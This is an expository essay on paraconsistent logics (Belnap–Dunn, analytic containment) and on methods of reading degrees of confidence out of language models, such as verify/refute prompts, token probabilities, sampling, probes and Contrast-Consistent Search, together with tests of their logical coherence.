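Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions from reports entered by several informants. The informants are usually reliable but sometimes disagree, and the computer has no way to investigate for itself. It can, however, keep two separate marks for each simple claim, one showing that somebody has reported it true and one showing that somebody has reported it false. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics*, describe the four resulting values:

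| Value | Reported true? | Reported false? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly true | yes | no |
| Exactly false | no | yes |
| Both (a glut) | yes | yes |
| Neither (a gap) | no | no |

The computer negates a claim by swapping its two marks. "A or B" has the true mark if at least one part has it, and the false mark if both parts do. "A and B" has the true mark if both parts have it, and the false mark if at least one part does. An argument is valid if its conclusion has the true mark whenever all its premises do. Logicians call this system Belnap–Dunn logic, after Belnap and J. Michael Dunn.

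Let A be "a UEFA team won" and B be "it rained in Madrid". Suppose one informant reports A, another reports not A, and a third reports that Madrid stayed dry. "A or B" and "not A" then both have the true mark, but B does not, so disjunctive syllogism fails here too. Disjunction introduction still holds. Unlike Priest's logic, Belnap–Dunn logic also loses excluded middle, because "A or not A" has no marks if nobody has reported anything about A.

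These rules can also hide a conflict. Suppose the reports about A conflict and nobody has entered any about B. "A or B" is marked true because A is, but it isn't marked false because B isn't. It therefore counts as exactly true, although the only report supporting it is disputed.

Bienvenu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a university database, which records that Ann is an associate professor and heads the AI chair. Its rules state that heads of chairs are full professors, that full professors are not associate professors, and that professors are not courses. These entries are inconsistent, so in classical logic they entail that Ann is a course. In the four-valued version, they entail that she both is and is not an associate professor, but not that she is a course.

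The protection depends on how the database's rules are worded. In classical logic, "full professors are not associate professors" is equivalent to "being both a full and an associate professor is impossible". In the four-valued version, the conflict over Ann doesn't make every claim follow under the first wording, but under the second the database cannot be satisfied, so every claim follows again.

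Bienvenu and colleagues also found that, for a widely used family of simple rule languages, earlier methods for querying such databases gave the same answers as they would if all the negative rules were deleted. A user could learn that Ann was an associate professor but could not ask whether the claim was undisputed. The researchers added an operator that lets users ask this.

A rival approach keeps classical logic and repairs the data. Dropping any one of three facts (that Ann heads the AI chair, that it is a chair, or that she is an associate professor) makes the database consistent. A cautious user can then accept only what follows no matter which fact is dropped, which here includes that Ann is a professor of some kind. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that each approach sometimes gives answers the other does not, even when their operator restricts the four-valued answers to undisputed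 claims.

### Giving up disjunction introduction

In Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, the premises must contain the conclusion's content. "A UEFA team won" does not mention rain, so it doesn't entail "A UEFA team won or it rained in Madrid", and Lewis's derivation stops at step 2. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to reason with language models' answers.

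In their version, every claim has a pair of values, one for truth and one for falsity, and each value can be true, false or undefined. The pairs combine according to Kleene's weak tables, so disjunction introduction (inferring "A or B" from A) fails when B is undefined.

Their definitions imply that step 4 fails as well. If A is a glut and B is exactly false, "A or B" and "not A" both count as true and B does not, just as in Belnap's computer. Analytic containment therefore blocks Lewis's derivation twice:

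| Logic | Disjunction introduction | Disjunctive syllogism | Excluded middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Priest's logic of paradox | keeps | drops | keeps |
| Belnap–Dunn | keeps | drops | drops |
| Analytic containment | drops | drops | drops |

All four logics keep conjunction introduction. Only Priest's also keeps both "A, therefore A or B" and "A or not A" even for contradictory claims.

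### Probability with gluts and gaps

Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, combined Belnap–Dunn logic with probability. Each possibility has a weight, and the weights add up to 1 as in ordinary probability, but a claim can be only true, only false, both or neither in each possibility. The probability of A is the total weight of the possibilities where A is true, including those where it is also false. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) sets out this model and a theorem that a short list of axioms describes it completely.

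Two familiar principles survive. If A entails C in Belnap–Dunn logic, C is at least as probable as A (monotonicity). The probability of "A or B" is still P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B) (inclusion–exclusion). Negation complementarity does not survive, because gluts count towards both A and "not A" while gaps count towards neither:

P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 + (weight of gluts about A) − (weight of gaps about A).

The credences of 0.8 and 0.8 in the earlier example add up to 1.6, so the probability of gluts must exceed that of gaps by 0.6. For example, we can give 0.6 to "both", 0.2 to "exactly true" and 0.2 to "exactly false". "A and not A" then has probability 0.6, and "A or not A" has probability 1. The claim about rain can have any probability, including 0, whereas the classical calculation gave every claim a probability of at least 0.6.

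Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad point out that even a boundedly rational agent can have gaps and gluts, because its information is limited and it can overlook inconsistencies. They also mention an approach by Childers, Majer and Milne that treats probabilities as frequencies obtained by sampling. A tester could easily produce such numbers by asking a language model 100 times whether A is true and another 100 times whether A is false, and the two counts of "yes" need not add up to 100.

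The theory permits any two numbers from 0 to 1 for A and "not A", so no such pair counts as a mistake. Giving 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "A or B" is still a mistake, because it violates monotonicity. The numbers measure how probable it is that the available information supports a claim, not how probable the claim is. Anyone who bought tickets on both A and "not A" at 0.8 each would still lose 0.6.

Juliana Bueno-Soler and Walter Carnielli developed related "paraconsistent probabilities" in 2016, and in 2021 they and Abilio Rodrigues published a version that measures evidence. Their logics include an operator that marks a claim as behaving classically. If it is certain that A behaves classically, the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1 again. A forecaster could mark the World Cup claim and leave a disputed news report unmarked.

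Goertzel (2021), in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, derived graded values in a different way. He wrote Belnap's four values as pairs of zeros and ones, with (1, 1) for "both", and averaged the pairs over many possible situations. He then converted the averages into the strength and confidence scores that the OpenCog AI framework uses.

### A language model as the informant

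In Allen and colleagues' system, a language model takes the place of Belnap's informants. A separate program does the reasoning and consults the model only about atomic claims, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". For each claim, it sends the model two prompts. One asks whether the claim is correct and requires the answer to end with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The other asks whether anyone can refute the claim and requires "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The program sends each prompt three times and takes the majority answer.

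The two results form the pair. A claim that the model verifies and does not refute is exactly true, and one that it both verifies and refutes is a glut. A result is "undefined" only when there is a failure, such as an answer without the required phrase or a connection that times out. Each prompt has three possible results, so there are nine possible pairs.

Allen and colleagues give the example "America was discovered in 1492". When prompted to verify it, the model wrote that the date fits the history of European exploration but not the whole history of human discovery, and concluded "CANNOT VERIFY". When prompted to refute it, the model mentioned indigenous peoples and Norse explorers but concluded "CANNOT REFUTE". Allen and colleagues interpret this gap as incomplete knowledge. But the model's answers included the relevant history, and the problem seems to be that the word "discovered"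 is ambiguous.

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which would undermine a proof that uses the same claim twice. The program therefore stores the first pair of values it obtains for each claim and reuses it. This caching makes the values stable but not more accurate, and if the first result happens to be wrong, it stays in place until someone clears it.

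### What the theorems guarantee

Allen and colleagues proved that an existing proof system for analytic containment remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values of the atomic claims. This means the system can derive every conclusion that follows from the premises, and no others.

An argument is valid in analytic containment if it works for every possible assignment of pairs to atomic claims. The pairs stored from a language model are one such assignment, so every valid argument works for them. Conversely, one could fill the store with any assignment, so no new arguments become valid. The theorems would therefore also hold if the pairs were chosen at random.

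Allen, Chhikara and colleagues make clear in the longer journal version of *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026) that the theorems cover how the program treats the values, not whether the values are right. The theorems also assume that the values stay fixed and that the text sent to the model expresses the claim faithfully. The program sends the formula as written, for example "Nonaddictive(valium)". This works for well-known names, but a claim about "compound7" would produce a gap because the label means nothing to the model.

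Completeness means that the proof system has a derivation for every argument that is valid under all possible assignments. It does not guarantee that the program can derive every truth in the model's training.

The theorems also don't show that the language model respects any logical rule, because the program applies the rules itself. It never queries the model about "A or B" or "not A", but computes their values from the stored pairs. The design therefore can't reveal whether the model would be less confident of "A or B" than of A. It is still a sensible way to build a reasoner from an unreliable source.

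### Results on factual questions

Allen and colleagues tested the paired prompts in May 2025 on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry) and the other from SimpleQA (short factual questions on general topics). They used three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout). For comparison, they asked each model for a single verdict of true or false.

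With paired prompts, the method gives a verdict only when the pair is exactly true or exactly false, and abstains on gluts and gaps. Coverage is the share of questions that get a verdict. The accuracy measure is macro-F1, where a perfect score is 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms separately for the true and the false answers, then averages the two results.

| Questions | Models | Macro-F1, paired prompts | Macro-F1, single verdict | Coverage, paired prompts |
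|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.699 | 0.633 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 0.559 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.736 | 0.657 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 0.570 | 49.9% |

On average, paired prompts raised macro-F1 by 0.062 and lowered coverage by about 46 percentage points. They used roughly twice as much text and, going by the reported averages, took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

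The comparison gives the paired prompts an advantage because their score excludes skipped questions, while the single-verdict score covers almost all questions. Any method that tends to skip hard questions will score better on the rest. Allen and colleagues argue that abstaining on gluts and gaps is better than abstaining on low confidence, since language models' confidence scores are often unreliable. But they did not test a method that skips the same number of questions because of low confidence, so their results don't show whether gluts and gaps are a better guide to which questions to skip.

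On GPQA, GPT-4o Mini scored lower with paired prompts than with a single verdict under all three wordings the researchers tried, even though it skipped 31 to 56 per cent of the questions. The largest gain from paired prompts was also on GPQA, where one wording raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.484 to 0.690 at 52 per cent coverage.

### Gluts and the wording of the prompts

About 30 per cent of all pairs were gluts, and 11 to 20 per cent were gaps, depending on the questions and the size of the model. Allen and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more common than missing knowledge, and that a glut reflects a real contradiction in what the model has learned.

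The prompts themselves offer another explanation. The "direct" wording simply asks whether the answer is correct or whether it can be refuted. The "zero-shot" wording adds step-by-step instructions, and these pull in opposite directions. The verification prompt tells the model that its goal "is not to find fault", while the refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. The "few-shot" wording adds worked examples to these instructions. On SimpleQA, averaging the two models in each family gives these shares:

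| Model family | Gluts, direct | Gluts, zero-shot | Gluts, few-shot | Gaps, direct | Gaps, zero-shot | Gaps, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 10.2% | 59.0% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude | 4.4% | 19.6% | 20.5% | 47.6% | 30.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama | 10.7% | 52.9% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 10.0% |

Allen and colleagues discuss the zero-shot figures, and describe the GPT models as prone to contradiction and the Claude models as more cautious. The Claude models do have the fewest gluts and the most gaps under every wording, but the wording matters at least as much as the model family. For GPT-4o, gluts rose from 5.8 per cent with the direct prompts to 56 per cent with the zero-shot ones, on the same questions. With direct prompts, gaps outnumbered gluts for five of the six models on SimpleQA and four of the six on GPQA, which reverses the general conclusion.

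So a large share of the gluts probably comes from asking a model to argue for an answer in one conversation and against it in another. The gluts are still meaningful, because a model that writes both "VERIFIED" and "REFUTED" about the same answer has contradicted itself, and a model with firm knowledge should give only one of those verdicts. But the label "glut" does not reliably distinguish conflicting knowledge from missing knowledge, because a change of wording can make one look like the other.

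The differences between topics are weaker evidence. Allen and colleagues report the most gluts for video games (63.6 per cent) and the fewest for history (35.7 per cent), but judging by these shares, the topics had only 11 and 14 questions. The models are also old, so the exact shares may not apply to current ones.

No pair in the tests contained the value "undefined". Without that value, Kleene's weak tables give the same results as the rules of Belnap's computer. The feature that makes disjunction introduction fail in analytic containment therefore did not affect the test results, and Belnap–Dunn logic would have given each compound claim the same value it received in the tests.

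### The medication knowledge base

The journal version applies the reasoner to a set of 228 statements about medicines, made up of 28 general rules and 200 facts covering 16 classes of drugs. Allen and colleagues deliberately included false rules, for example that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives that includes Valium) are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and checked each one with GPT-4o.

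The program found 92 gluts and 2 gaps. The gluts included claims that opioids are not addictive (25), that antipsychotics have no effect on metabolism (15), that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma (11) and that benzodiazepines are not addictive (11). An interpretation still satisfied all 940 statements, so no explosion occurred. The run took 760 seconds, nearly all spent waiting for GPT-4o.

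These gluts differ from the ones in the question tests. For "Valium is not addictive", GPT-4o answered "CANNOT VERIFY" and "REFUTED", which are consistent. The conflict was between GPT-4o's answer and the false rule that produced the statement. The 92 gluts are disagreements between the database and the model, so they are not evidence that GPT-4o contradicted itself.

The method can find planted errors, including some that a check for internal consistency would miss. For example, the false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive contradicts nothing else in the database, so detecting it requires outside knowledge. But a developer could find the same disagreements without a paraconsistent logic, by comparing a list of the derived statements with a list of the model's verdicts. The logic becomes useful when the program has to continue reasoning from both lists together.

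Allen and colleagues argue that contradictions then stay local and visible, and that the program can identify which conclusions are disputed. Contradictions do stay local in the sense that a conflict over Valium doesn't affect unrelated claims about asthma, but it does affect conclusions that depend on the disputed claim. Suppose the database also contained the rule that doctors may prescribe non-addictive drugs for long periods. In analytic containment, "Valium is not addictive" still counts as true even though it also counts as false, so the program would conclude that doctors may prescribe Valium for long periods. To prevent this, the program must record which premises each conclusion depends on and warn the user about disputed ones.

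Allen and colleagues left a full error analysis to future work. They also left open how often a classical reasoner would fail on the same model's answers, and how useful the warnings would be in practice.

### Recovering the lost inferences

The most serious objection to these logics is that they reject disjunctive syllogism even where there is no contradiction. Suppose one entry in a hospital record states that a patient takes either warfarin or heparin, and another states that the patient does not take warfarin. Any nurse would conclude that the patient takes heparin. None of the three paraconsistent logics permits this inference, because each allows that the entry about warfarin may be a glut.

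All three logics accept a weaker rule, under which "A or B" and "not A" imply "B, or A is both true and false". The program can therefore conclude that either the patient takes heparin or the information about warfarin is contradictory. If the database's author can rule out the contradiction, the program can conclude that the patient takes heparin. Both the operator that Bienvenu and colleagues use and the one in Bueno-Soler and Carnielli's logics can express that a claim behaves classically.

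Belnap–Dunn probability shows how much the possibility of a contradiction costs. By monotonicity and inclusion–exclusion,

P(B) ≥ P(A ∨ B) + P(¬A) − 1 − P(A ∧ ¬A).

This bound is the classical one for disjunctive syllogism minus the probability of a contradiction about A. If both entries in the hospital record have probability 0.95, classical probability guarantees a probability of at least 0.9 for heparin. If the probability of contradictory information about warfarin is 0.05, that minimum falls to 0.85. If a reasoner has credence 0.8 in both A and "not A", the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.6, and the guaranteed minimum for an unrelated B falls to zero. A reasoner with few gluts therefore loses little by giving up the unrestricted rule, but one with as many as GPT-4o had under the zero-shot prompts would often have no sound basis for using it.

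## Getting a degree of confidence out of a language model

The share of contradictory verdicts in Allen and colleagues' tests depended heavily on how they worded the prompts. A model's numerical confidence depends at least as much on how it is asked for. The four common readouts can give four different numbers for forecast A, that a UEFA team will win the 2030 World Cup.

### The probability of "yes"

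The investigator asks the model "Will a UEFA team win the 2030 World Cup? Answer yes or no" and looks at the probabilities it computes for the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.45, "yes" 0.03, "No" 0.32, "Probably" 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.05.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street 2024) considers three ways to turn such figures into a credence. Taking the probability of "Yes" alone gives 0.45, but ignores other ways of saying yes. Adding the probability of "yes" gives 0.48, but the totals for yes and no then add up to only 0.80, because other tokens have the rest. Dividing 0.48 by 0.80 gives 0.6. Keeling and Street reject this too, because it ignores "Probably", which is a sensible answer. They see no obvious way to combine the probability of that token with the degree of confidence the word itself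 expresses.

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities of yes and no sum to 1 within one question, but it does not guarantee negation complementarity, which concerns the answers to two separate questions, one about A and one about "not A". The result is also less trustworthy when the total is small. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used this method with an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The median total was 0.979 for questions about a single label and 0.974 for their negations, but the total was below 0.8 for 29.8 per cent of the questions containing "or".

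### A stated percentage

The investigator can instead ask for a percentage and take the number the model writes. This measures the confidence the model reports, and the reported numbers are heavily skewed toward round ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the most probable answers in two models. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five had 92 and 94 per cent of the probability, though they are 21 of the 101 whole numbers. On a scale from 0 to 20, they still had 67 and 70 per cent.

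According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also round, saying 50 when they mean 47, and listeners take round numbers as approximate. But rounding can break the axioms of probability even without any confusion about the claims. If three outcomes are equally likely and exactly one must happen, each has probability 1/3, and a model that rounds each to 35 per cent gives them a total of 105 per cent. A scale of phrases can cause a similar problem. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, including "Better than even" for 0.5 to 0.6 and "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7, and a credence of exactly 0.6 fits both.

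The number also varies by chance. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude's repeated ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on one set of questions and 0.127 on another. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If "60%" had probability 0.7 and "70%" had 0.3, the result would be 63 per cent.

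Averaging doesn't help if the model always reports certainty. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo reported a confidence of 100 for every answer to 250 logic questions, but got only about two thirds right. When told to think again, GPT-4-turbo often changed answers it had reported as certain.

### The share of repeated answers

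Another method is to ask the yes-or-no question 100 times in separate conversations and count the answers. If 60 are "yes", the readout is 0.6, give or take about 5 percentage points for chance. This method measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which the user's settings can change.

The main setting is the temperature, T. The program divides the model's score for each candidate token by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so that token k gets

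p(k) = e^(x(k)/T) ÷ (sum of e^(x(i)/T) over all tokens i),

where x(k) is its score. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Other temperatures change the expected share of "yes" as follows:

| Temperature | Expected share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 55% |

A setting called top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p = 0.5, only "yes" remains in this example, so all 100 answers are "yes".

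Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no top-p restriction, since this leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. For one-word answers, though, the share of samples that answer "yes" then only approximates the model's probability of "yes". Sampling can give more information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may differ between samples.

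It also isn't clear why the share should match a credence. A human forecaster who is 60 per cent confident in A could reasonably answer "yes" all 100 times. Keeling and Street accept that sampling may prove reliable, but note that nobody has described a mechanism that would make it so.

### A probe

Dies and colleagues measured the stability of beliefs with probes. To build a probe, a researcher runs many statements known to be true or false through the model and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researcher fits a simple formula that uses these activations to separate the true statements from the false ones, then applies it to the activations for the statement A.

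The score measures how closely A's activations resemble those of the true training statements, so it depends on which statements the researcher chose. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such probes rank negated statements almost exactly backwards in a model's early layers but handle them well in the middle layers.

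The labels can also be ambiguous. If the model answers every training question correctly, the probe may have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two always match. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of this problem. A forecast has no correct label yet, so a researcher has to train the probe on settled claims and assume that it also works on A.

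### When readouts disagree

The four readouts measure the probability of a word, a written report, the frequency of an answer and a resemblance between activations. Even two written reports from the same model can differ. In Pawitan and Holmes's test on causal judgement, GPT-4-turbo stated a confidence of at least 95 for 78 per cent of its answers. When they asked it for fair betting odds that its answers were correct, it gave even odds 22 per cent of the time and lower odds otherwise. Taken literally, those odds mean that no answer was more likely to be right than wrong. The model may have used "odds" in another sense, since Pawitan and Holmes found that the models interpreted the word differently.

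An apparent breach of logic may come from the readout, the method used to get a degree of confidence out of the model. If a model gives 0.4 to A and 0.4 to "not A", its judgement may be incoherent, or the readout may lower the probability of every "yes". Li and colleagues found that two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B erred in opposite directions, and concluded that the incoherence comes partly from the readout. Comparing confidences from different readouts is even less reliable. A token probability of 0.6 for A and a stated 50 per cent for "A or B" do not show that the model violates disjunction introduction under either readout. An investigator should use one readout for all the related claims, then repeat the test with another.

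### One price for every wording

Equivalent claims entail each other, so they must be equally probable. A readout should therefore give a claim the same number under every equivalent wording. Dragonevskiy calls this requirement the law of one price. If a model's readout is 0.6 for one wording of A and 0.5 for another, and these numbers are used as betting prices, a bettor can buy at 0.5, sell at 0.6 and gain 0.1 whether or not A is true.

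The hard part is deciding which wordings are equivalent. "Will a UEFA team win the 2030 World Cup?" and "Is it true that a UEFA team will win the 2030 World Cup?" can safely be treated as equivalent. "Will the 2030 champions come from UEFA?" assumes there will be champions, so a cautious forecaster could answer it differently. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) defines two texts as equivalent, relative to a particular question, if they carry the same information about its answer. Listing a patient's symptoms in a different order preserves equivalence in this sense, but a free paraphrase may not.

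Language models often give different probabilities to the same claim when the question is worded differently. Keeling and Street point out that a model can assign one probability to "yes" for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and another for "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so reading a credence from either prompt favours one wording arbitrarily. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) explains that adding up the probabilities of all the answers that mean "yes" doesn't solve this, because the total can still depend on the prompt.

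An investigator can force a model's degrees of confidence to agree, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Dragonevskiy forced agreement between pairs of paraphrases in an untrained base model, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent.

### Noise and stable inconsistency

Suppose a model gives 0.62 to A and 0.45 to "not A", a total of 1.07 instead of 1. The inconsistency might be lasting or an accident of that run, so the investigator asks both questions again. If the new answers are 0.60 and 0.46, the total is 1.06. The total has changed by only 0.01, much less than the amount by which it exceeds 1, so the excess looks stable.

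Li and colleagues used this idea to calculate a noise floor, the average breach that a coherent model with the same random variation would show. For each pair of questions, they took the difference between the totals from the two rounds and divided it by √2, because the difference between two noisy readings varies √2 times as much as one reading. They applied this to Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers yes-or-no questions directly with a probability. Its answers missed negation complementarity by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise floor of 0.013. Averaging the two rounds left the breach at 0.063, whereas a breach caused only by noise would have shrunk by nearly a third.

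Part of a stable breach may come from the question's wording, and repeating the question does not show how much. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents the same record of coin tosses in four wordings and uses the differences between the answers as a noise floor. Li and colleagues had no such control, and cite an audit in which Jev's negation breaches were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In their own tests, "not X" and "one of the other two labels" meant the same thing, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060, almost as much as the negation breach. Jev's answers are therefore incoherent, but the word "not" may not be the cause.

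Rounding is easier to rule out. Andrews and Sarkar told models to report four decimal places, so rounding alone could produce an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. In their baseline test with GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was about 40 times that limit.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem of training labels by using negation complementarity in their place. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

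1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer gives the versions away.
4. Fit a probe that assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions and makes (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² as small as possible on average.
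5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probability that the answer is yes.

The first term in step 4 is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. Alone, it would let a probe give 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Burns and colleagues describe this second term as the law of excluded middle, but it requires much more. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are compatible with excluded middle, but they incur a penalty of 0.16, which disappears only when one of the two is 0. The second term may suit questions such as "Are cats mammals?", but it would push a probe towards certainty about the World Cup.

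On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers in the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

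These results suggested that CCS had found something like belief. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that meeting the constraint cannot show this. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁻ to 1 − p⁺. Both terms are then zero for every question, so a probe that detects length meets the constraint perfectly.

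The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly predicted her opinion. The Alice result is more worrying because ordinary text is full of other people's opinions.

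The consistency constraint may have contributed little to the method's success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that a simpler method, which finds the main direction of variation between the paired activations without a consistency term, is 97 to 98 per cent as effective. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that removing the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions does not ensure that the next most prominent one reflects knowledge.

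### Probing in 2026

More recently, in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's judgement from the form of its answer. They trained probes using labels for whether a proposed answer was correct, then showed the model the same answer under different instructions and compared the activations. The activations differed mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which they removed from the probe.

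They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The original probe scored 0.815 under the ordinary question. The table gives averages for four models under instructions that the researchers had not used to find the directions:

| Instruction | Original probe | Probe after removal | Probe trained on that instruction | Model's own answer |
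|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Answer "No" if correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Answer "False" if correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Answer "0" if correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

This is good evidence that negating a question can change a model's answer even though the model still contains information about its original judgement. Some apparent contradictions between A and "not A" may therefore come from how the model expresses its judgement. But the result does not show that the models have coherent credences, because AUROC measures only ranking. A probe could rank every claim correctly and still give A and "not A" scores that sum to 1.4. The correctness questions also had known answers, unlike the World Cup forecast.

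### Whether the numbers are credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. These researchers can't just be referring to next-token probabilities, because the credences they attribute concern films and football as well as tokens. They also mean more than that a model's numbers are usefully calibrated, since many of them want models to be honest about their internal states, and a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, without reporting its own internal states.

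Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that such credences exist. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes show that activations carry information about truth, but that information might not come in degrees, or even resemble belief. Even if models have credences, the probability of "yes", stated percentages and repeated sampling may all be inaccurate measures of them. This last argument is the strongest, because distortions in these measures are easy to demonstrate whatever one thinks about machine minds.

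Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a language model's internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes obeying the probability axioms and giving equivalent sentences the same value. It should be uniform, so that one method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output. All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. CCS relied on coherence, but a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can also satisfy its coherence constraint.

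Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. When Jang and colleagues pushed activations along their probe's direction, the models' answers shifted accordingly for every model and set of questions under the yes-or-no format. Uniformity has less support, because Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction representing truth can differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. This gap is serious for undecided claims such as A, because nobody can check a probe's accuracy on A before 2030. Until then, confidence in its score for A depends on the probe working across subjects.

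*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a less demanding, behavioural approach. It treats a belief as a hidden variable that each answer measures with some noise, and tests whether attributing the belief to a model helps predict its choices in decision problems. For highly capable models it does, and the probabilities they state are relatively good measures of the belief. This partly answers Keeling and Street's objection that a single report is a matter of chance. The result does not show that the hidden variable is a mental state, and decision problems are only a small part of what people use models for.

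Users act on the numbers whether or not they are credences. Li and colleagues describe automated systems that flag a claim when its probability passes a threshold. If such a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting a claim and 0.6 to the evidence not supporting it, its action depends on which question the developer asked.

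## Tests of negation, excluded middle and disjunction in language models

A researcher can test a single classical rule by applying one readout to a set of logically related claims and checking whether the resulting numbers are consistent with the rule. Li and colleagues did this in September 2026 with Jev, the TypeSafe model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and with two readouts of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Both models were then less than two months old.

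Each of their 160 items has three possible labels. In 100 items, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it reads passages from a medical study and judges whether they support a yes, no or inconclusive answer to a research question. Every question includes a statement that exactly one label applies, but many of the labels are open to dispute. For the hypothesis that routine screening has no impact on substance abuse prevention, for example, 60 of 100 human annotators chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment.

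Call the labels X, Y and Z. For each label, Li and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?

A tenth question asks which label applies. In the table, s(X), n(X) and d(X) are the probabilities of "yes" to the three questions in order, and c(X) is the probability of X as the answer to the tenth. The Qwen column uses the probability of the word "yes".

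| Requirement | Formula | Mean breach, Jev | Mean breach, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation sum to one | s(X) + n(X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| A label and the disjunction of the others sum to one | s(X) + d(X) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three labels sum to one | s(X) + s(Y) + s(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
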